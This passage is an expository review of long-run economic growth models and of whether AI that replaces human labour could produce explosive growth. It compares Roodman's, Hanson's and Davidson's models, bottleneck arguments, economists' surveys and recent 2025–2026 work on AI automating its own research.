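GWP rose only about 1.5-fold between 1820 and 1870. In the model, that should have raised growth by about a quarter, but average growth in the next period was two and a half times as high. Growth stayed above the model's rate until the 1970s and has been below it since the 1980s. A smooth curve fitted to a single step up in growth would produce much the same errors, because it would rise too early, then too slowly, and would keep rising after the step had ended.

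Roodman agrees that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. He thinks richer models, such as Galor and Weil's, explain both the industrial revolution and the recent slowdown better than his own does. But those models also contain the feedback between population and ideas, so a break around 1800 does not rule out that feedback. In Jones's model and in Galor and Weil's, the feedback gradually raises growth, and a structural change then speeds growth up further.

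The step explanation also depends on what happened before 1500, a period for which the data are poor. Davidson's tests suggested that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution, while Garfinkel reached a different conclusion in a longer analysis. The answer affects the forecast. When Davidson fitted Roodman's model to historical data, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 was above 50 percent if the data started in 1300 or earlier, but not if they started in 1600 or later.

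Growth probably rose in more than one step, since it also seems to have risen around 10,000 BCE, when people began to farm. Philippon similarly describes productivity in the distant past as a series of straight lines with different slopes. Someone who accepts two or more steps needs a reason to think there will be no others. But the step explanation provides no date for the next step, and until one comes it gives no grounds for growth to rise above its present rate, so a forecaster who accepts it should expect growth to stay near that rate.

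### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of history into modes, each with its own constant growth rate. In his model, faster-growing parts of the economy overtake slower ones. He suggests that each mode becomes possible only when the economy is large, dense or advanced enough, which would explain why growth did not speed up earlier. He also uses the model to estimate what a shift to another mode would look like.

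Robin Hanson fitted two versions of a growth model to 54 observations, based mainly on Brad De Long's series. The simpler version adds up four exponentials. The last of these, the industrial mode, doubles every 15 years, or grows 4.7 percent a year, and has been the largest since 1903. In this version, growth stopped accelerating because the industrial mode took over.

Hanson prefers a version with only three modes, in which the change from one to the next can be sudden or gradual:

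| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 12% | 2020 |

He combines an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). A large a makes the transition sharp, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. He estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, he estimates it at 0.094, perhaps because farming and industry made each other more productive.

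Hanson's preferred fit does not explain why growth stopped accelerating, because it implies that growth should still be rising. When two modes contribute equally, total growth is the average of their rates. That puts growth at about 5.7 percent in 2020 and, because the transition is so slow, at only about 8 percent in 2100. Actual growth is about 3.5 percent, so Hanson's fit, like Roodman's, predicts faster growth than we observe. Part of the gap may come from the data. According to Roodman, De Long added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods, which raises estimated growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

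The simpler version also does better in Hanson's own check. Using only data up to 1900, it predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The preferred version predicts a 22-fold increase, mainly because it puts the takeover by industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

Both versions fit his data much more closely than a power law does, with average errors under 2 percent compared with 10 percent. But they have more adjustable parameters, and the series includes the period before language developed, when even Roodman doubts that his model applies. The comparison shows that a sequence of steady growth rates is a serious alternative to smooth acceleration, but it does not establish that this alternative is correct.

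The forecast of another mode is much weaker, because it depends on two or three past transitions. If the next transition speeds growth up as much as they did, Hanson's preferred version gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) calls the evidence for such a mode weak. The possible dates range from 1976 to 2120, depending on which transition he uses and how he measures the length of a mode, and two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he wrote.

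### A pause in the acceleration

The slowdown could also be temporary, with no change in the process that drives growth. Technological progress may be uneven, with some advances quickly opening the way to many others, followed by a period when few are feasible. Roodman gives the example of aviation, which was transformed in the half century before the first moon landing and the Boeing 747 but has changed much less in the half century since.

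Theory gives some support to the idea that steady growth is temporary, since most models without an outside source of growth produce steady growth only by coincidence. But Roodman allows that the last two centuries may be either a temporary departure from acceleration or a transition to slower growth. The difficulty of explaining a constant rate is a reason to expect the rate to change, but not a reason to expect it to rise rather than fall.

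Past slowdowns are a poor guide to how this one will end, because the economy grew much less during them. Since 1900, output in the frontier countries has grown 10- to 15-fold without a clear rise in the growth rate. Davidson takes this as a sign that the cause is systematic, and the fall in births is a well-documented candidate. If the slowdown is only a pause, it must have some other cause that will end by itself, and nobody has identified one. A pause is therefore the least convincing of these explanations, although it can't be excluded.

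If this explanation is right, anchoring is a mistake in the long run, because growth would eventually return to the rate that the size of the economy implies. The explosion would be delayed by roughly the length of the pause, which can't be inferred from the explanation.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

The coming decline in population growth should test these explanations. Semi-endogenous models predict that income growth at the frontier will fall a few decades after growth in the number of researchers slows. If income growth stays near 2 percent, that would support the simpler version of Hanson's modes, Garfinkel's step and Peretto's model. If it rises while birth rates stay low and machines have not replaced much human labour, it becomes much more likely that acceleration had only paused.

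Better evidence about the distant past would help to distinguish a step from a long acceleration. GWP grew about 136-fold between 5000 BCE and 1500, which should have raised the growth rate about 15-fold if Roodman's estimate of B is right. If archaeologists and historians established that growth was roughly constant over those 6,500 years, the feedback between size and growth must have been much weaker than he estimates. The effect should be large enough to detect even in fairly rough population figures, but this would require independent evidence for different estimates of the same population, which most estimates now lack.

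Falling births and diminishing returns are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict slow growth as long as research depends on a limited number of people. Their predictions would differ if research effort grew much faster than it has since 1930. Technology growth would then accelerate sharply if φ were near Roodman's long-run figure, but with φ at −2.1, research effort would have to grow by about 31 percent a year to sustain technology growth of 10 percent.

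## What the models predict if AI can replace human labour

Davidson expects growth to accelerate again if machines can replace human workers, because more output would then lead to more labour, as it did before the demographic transition. His forecast therefore depends on when, if ever, such machines arrive.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson's first premise is that growth accelerated while higher output led to more people, and stopped accelerating when it no longer did. He then imagines that Google announces robots that can do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. Total labour becomes human labour plus robot labour, and society can invest part of its output in building more robots. These robots find more ideas, which raise output further. Higher output would then increase labour, as it did when it led to more people, so he thinks we should expect growth to accelerate again.

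The historical premises are plausible but uncertain, because growth before 1900 may have risen in steps and falling births may not fully explain why the acceleration ended. Davidson therefore adds an argument that doesn't depend on either premise. It uses ordinary models of growth since 1900. In these models, extra laptops, for example, stop raising output once there is nobody left to use them. AI that replaced both the laptop and its user would remove that limit, and most of these models then predict explosive growth.

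In many of these models, the crucial condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds 1. Some quantity of machines, perhaps a very large one, can then completely replace any worker. Perfect substitution is a stronger condition, under which a machine worker is always worth the same number of human workers.

### Before and after full automation

Growth rises with the size of the economy when α + λ/(1 − φ) > 1, where α is the combined exponent on the inputs, other than technology, that grow with output. The table applies this condition to Roodman's illustrative exponents and sets technology's contribution, λ/(1 − φ), to 0.32, the value implied by Bloom and his co-authors' estimate.

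| Situation | Inputs that grow with output | α | α + 0.32 | Does growth rise with size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | Capital, people, skills | 0.9 | 1.22 | Yes |
| Now | Capital, perhaps skills | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.62 to 0.92 | No |
| Full automation | Capital, including machine workers | 0.9 | 1.22 | Yes |

Full automation brings the total back to its old value, because machines take over the exponents that belonged to people and their skills.

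Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach the same condition with a simpler model. Output is technology multiplied by K^β, where K is all capital, including machine workers. Growth accelerates if β exceeds 0.68. If doubling the number of factories and machine workers would double output, β is 1, well above the threshold.

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. If research effort rises in proportion to output, the total of 1.22 replaces a in the earlier formula B = 1 − 1/a, giving a feedback exponent of about 0.18. An economy starting at 3.5 percent growth would then take almost 140 years to reach 30 percent. Full automation would have to raise the growth rate directly to cause explosive growth within a few years.

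### How fast machine workers could multiply

It might well do so. Human populations grow by a few percent a year at most, while a society can build machines as fast as it can pay for them. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the effect in a model without any technological progress:

Y = A·L^0.7·K^0.3

L is the number of workers, human or machine, K is ordinary capital, and A is constant. Society invests a share s of its output, partly in machine workers that cost c dollars each and partly in ordinary capital. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so growth settles at a constant rate. Using American figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, they find that this rate exceeds 30 percent a year if

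c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The estimate of c is based on a figure of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain. Dividing the brain's yearly total by the number of operations that a dollar's worth of hardware performs in a year gives about $15,000 per worker. The economy then has to invest about 20 percent of its output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries and below those in East Asia. Delays of a few years between investment and working machines reduce growth only slightly.

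This result assumes that equipment loses far less than 30 percent of its value each year. If everything wore out at 20 percent a year, investment would have to add 50 percent to the stock each year for it to grow by 30 percent, and the required investment share would rise from 20 to about 33 percent. The estimate also assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that hardware costs no more when demand for it soars. But it leaves out new ideas, which would speed up growth further.

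In this model, the growth rate jumps because workers become cheap to produce, then stays constant, so growth is explosive but not super-exponential. The result does not depend on the historical feedback between population and ideas.

### Dates that depend on when AI arrives

Davidson's growth multiplier model gives a median of 2082 for the first year of explosive growth. In the model, growth speeds up only as gross world product (GWP) rises from its starting point, so a delay at the start also delays explosive growth. If growth stays at its present rate for three more decades before accelerating, as in Davidson's example, the median moves to about 2110.

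That leaves some 60 years between the start of the acceleration and explosive growth, because the model uses feedback at its historical strength. Models of automation can give a much shorter gap. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. That economy reaches a singularity, the equivalent of Roodman's explosion date, within six years. The models differ so much that even if we knew when AI would replace human labour, the date of explosive growth would still depend on which model we chose.

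The date when AI could replace human labour is also uncertain. In 2021, Davidson cited several estimates of the chance of human-level AI or full automation by 2080. His own, based on earlier technologies, was about 15 percent, while Ajeya Cotra's was about 70 percent. AI practitioners gave about 30 or 60 percent, depending on how the survey framed the question. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks was 2047.

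Davidson's main report puts the probability of explosive growth this century at over 10 percent. He multiplies a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one-third that explosive growth follows. Both inputs are lower bounds, so the result is compatible with his overall estimate of about 30 percent, which he gives in an appendix. The higher figure requires less cautious inputs, such as a 60 percent chance that the AI arrives and a 50 percent chance that explosive growth follows.

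Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. That figure already includes the chance that advanced AI never arrives, as does Davidson's 30 percent. But Karger and colleagues describe the even odds as conditional on advanced AI, and Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's figure the same way.

### Essential tasks that resist automation

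Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend on the tasks that are hardest to improve. If production needs every task, and cheap output from one cannot make up for a shortage in another, the task that improves most slowly limits growth in the whole economy. As machines make the other tasks cheap, spending shifts to whatever still needs people. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it could hold growth down even if nearly all tasks were automated.

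Automating most tasks, but not all, could still produce years of very fast growth. Suppose production needs tasks in fixed proportions, machines take over 90 percent of the work at no cost, and all the workers move to the other 10 percent. Output rises tenfold and then stops growing. If that takes 20 years, it adds growth of about 12 percent a year. If it takes less than nine years, growth exceeds 30 percent. With 99 percent of the work automated, output could rise a hundredfold, enough for about 17 years of 30 percent growth.

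Essential human tasks therefore limit how large the economy becomes, but they don't rule out a period of explosive growth before it reaches that limit. Sustaining 30 percent growth in this example would require the share of work that still needs people to shrink by about 23 percent every year. Davidson makes a similar point about the 2017 model, in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and keeping growth higher requires continual automation. So faster growth would require AI to automate work much more quickly than earlier machines did.

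Davidson finds the objection partly convincing. He accepts that an essential task might never be automated, perhaps because people want a human to do it, as with a carer, but replies that firms might eventually automate all such tasks or reorganise their work to do without them. Erdil and Besiroglu find the preference for human work less convincing as an objection, and think that people who raise it may not be taking seriously the idea of AI that can flexibly replace workers. But some customers would pay for a human even if the machine were just as good, so better AI would not necessarily remove this limit.

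Benjamin Jones, an economist who also commented on Davidson's report, has since applied the same reasoning to research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Very capable AI might therefore speed up software design much more than cancer research, where clinical trials take time however good the ideas are.

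### Does the result depend on exact parameter values?

The economist Samuel Hammond objects that explosive growth follows only if the parameters take particular values. But under full automation, the direction of the result is fairly robust. Machines would raise α to about 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.68 on Bloom's estimate of φ and 0.75 on Roodman's less favourable one. Constant growth, by contrast, requires the total to equal exactly 1.

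The objection is much stronger for partial automation. In the model behind the table, people and skills have a combined exponent of 0.6. For growth to accelerate, machines would have to take over about 63 percent of that contribution if φ is −2.1, and 75 percent if φ is −3. These figures assume that more of one input can partly make up for less of another. If tasks are instead strongly complementary, even automating 95 percent of the work may not be enough.

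The timing is also sensitive to φ. Growth would take almost 140 years to reach 30 percent with φ at −2.1, but about 47 years with φ at 0.2, Roodman's long-run estimate. So Hammond's objection does little to weaken the claim that full automation would speed up growth, but it does weaken any forecast of when growth would pass 30 percent.

### Physical and political limits

Explosive growth would also require people to extract materials, build power stations, run experiments and adapt their institutions far faster than they do now. Davidson replies that the rewards for removing such obstacles would be huge. Some businesses already grow by 30 percent a year, and AI workers could think faster than people. Bacteria can double in ten minutes, so rapid growth of a complex system is physically possible.

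The bacteria show only that growth can be fast while food lasts. The comparison with businesses is also weak, because a growing firm can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole cannot do. Davidson admits that the arguments on both sides are speculative, and puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth at less than half. Several unlikely bottlenecks can together pose a substantial risk. If five independent bottlenecks each had a 10 percent chance of preventing 30 percent growth, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 percent.

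Governments might also restrict AI. Davidson thinks only one country would need to remove the barriers to growth. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grew by 40 percent a year while the others grew by 2 percent. World growth would be 11.5 percent in the first year and would pass 30 percent after about seven years. But that country would still need materials and equipment from abroad, which the others could withhold.

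Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation a serious obstacle, but think that preventing explosive growth would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. This would become harder as the cost of training AI fell. They find none of the nine counterarguments they examine decisive, and they complain that many lack numbers. For example, they think someone who says that land or energy will limit growth should say at what growth rate this would happen.

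Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion.

### Signs of an approaching acceleration

If machines were on course to replace labour, economic data should show signs of it beforehand, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus devised seven tests for such signs and applied them to American data up to 2014. Five of the trends were inconsistent with an approaching acceleration in growth. The other two were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that they implied an acceleration only around 2100.

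Davidson accepts these results as a reason to doubt that explosive growth will begin within about 20 years, but he thinks they provide little evidence about later dates. The tests extend gradual trends, so they could miss a technology that improved suddenly, and the data end before the recent advances in AI.

More recent figures still show no acceleration in productivity. Total factor productivity grew by about 1 percent a year in the United States over the five years to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues. There is no sign yet of a boost comparable to the 0.65 percentage points a year that the spread of computers arguably added in the late 1990s. Nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives in a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity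 by 1.4 percent in total over the next three.

The AI industry itself is growing explosively. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the revenue of AI companies about threefold, so the objection that no part of the economy is growing by 30 percent a year no longer holds. But new industries often grow quickly from a small base, and this one will greatly affect GWP growth only if it keeps growing fast once it is a large part of the economy.

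### What economists expect

Most economists do not expect explosive growth. In the survey that Davidson used in 2021, experts forecast on average that world output per person would grow by 2.1 percent a year up to 2100. Every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that the average would stay below 5 percent. Davidson warned that the survey had shown respondents growth figures only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned advanced AI, which might have led them to overlook extreme outcomes.

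Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts about AI and the American economy from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

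| Forecast of annual US growth | Economists | AI experts | Top forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045–2049, all scenarios considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

The figures are medians. The typical economist's 90th percentile for growth in 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario was 7 percent, less than a quarter of the threshold for explosive growth. The lack of a question about AI was therefore not the main reason the earlier survey's forecasts were low.

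The economists said they were cautious mostly because new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought unrest or many people leaving work might slow growth in the rapid scenario.

These forecasts don't directly test Davidson's claim, which is about what would happen if AI actually replaced human workers. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent now. That economist therefore expects most of the labour force to remain even when AI is capable of most work. Karger and colleagues also find that experts disagree more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it will arrive, so better forecasts of AI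 progress would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

The survey is good evidence that explosive growth is a minority view, but weaker evidence that it is wrong. Few economists specialise in growth over such long periods, and the adoption of past technologies may not predict the adoption of machines that can help install themselves. But Davidson's models leave out most of the delays that the economists describe.

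### Models of automation in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer research asks whether AI could speed up its own development, and whether that would speed up the whole economy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simple version of the first step. The amount of AI labour, L, is computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Putting this into the usual equation for ideas gives

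dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ is defined as before, and β is 1 − φ in the earlier notation. If λ exceeds β, software improves at an increasing rate even with fixed computing power. Bloom's estimate for the whole American economy gives a λ/β of only 0.32, so this can happen only if returns to software research are much better than average.

The feedback loops may be strong enough to sustain accelerating progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, which is the threshold. Their measure of research effort includes computing power for experiments, so the loop would be weaker if that computing power stayed fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that the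 software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80 percent for one in which it expands chip production.

AI does not yet do all this research. To find out whether its partial contribution is already enough, Cunningham and colleagues multiply λ/β by two more quantities. The first is the effect of software efficiency on AI capabilities, which they put at 6.5 when measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests of AI systems. The second is the increase in research effort from one more point on that index. The product has to exceed 1, so one more point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

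Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, after the models' scores had risen about 16 points since February 2025. From this, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point. Productivity would have had to rise 11- to 12-fold to meet the threshold. They consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback is getting stronger.

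That conclusion depends heavily on which estimates are used. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, as one estimate they list suggests, λ/β would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the actual gain. If AI had only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, still below the threshold. The calculation shows which measurements matter, but current data are too poor to settle the question.

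Economic growth might not accelerate even if AI progress does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising software, from the broader ones that most work requires. AI could improve very quickly at tasks with easily checked answers and much more slowly at the rest. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of economic models that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

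Other models link the two processes through money or data. In the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, higher output pays for more research, and growth becomes explosive if this loop and the technological one together outweigh diminishing returns. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, economic activity generates data, which allow machines to take over more tasks. Output can then become infinite in a finite time. Unlike Nordhaus's result, this doesn't require that machines can easily replace workers at the outset, because the range of tasks machines can do expands as data accumulate.

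Fits to long-run data play little role in this work. Cunningham and colleagues use data on AI research, and Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress. Erdil and Besiroglu mention the long acceleration as supporting evidence, but say their argument would still be persuasive even if the underlying theory explained history badly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites von Foerster's equation for world population and treats the same kind of growth as a hypothesis about software. As Roodman does, it adds randomness to a model of accelerating growth to study how uncertain the explosion date is.

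These models don't predict 7 percent growth now, so today's slower growth is not evidence against them. But they rest on a few years of measurements from one industry and on assumptions about how far machines can replace people, rather than on the thousands of years of data used to fit the long-run models.
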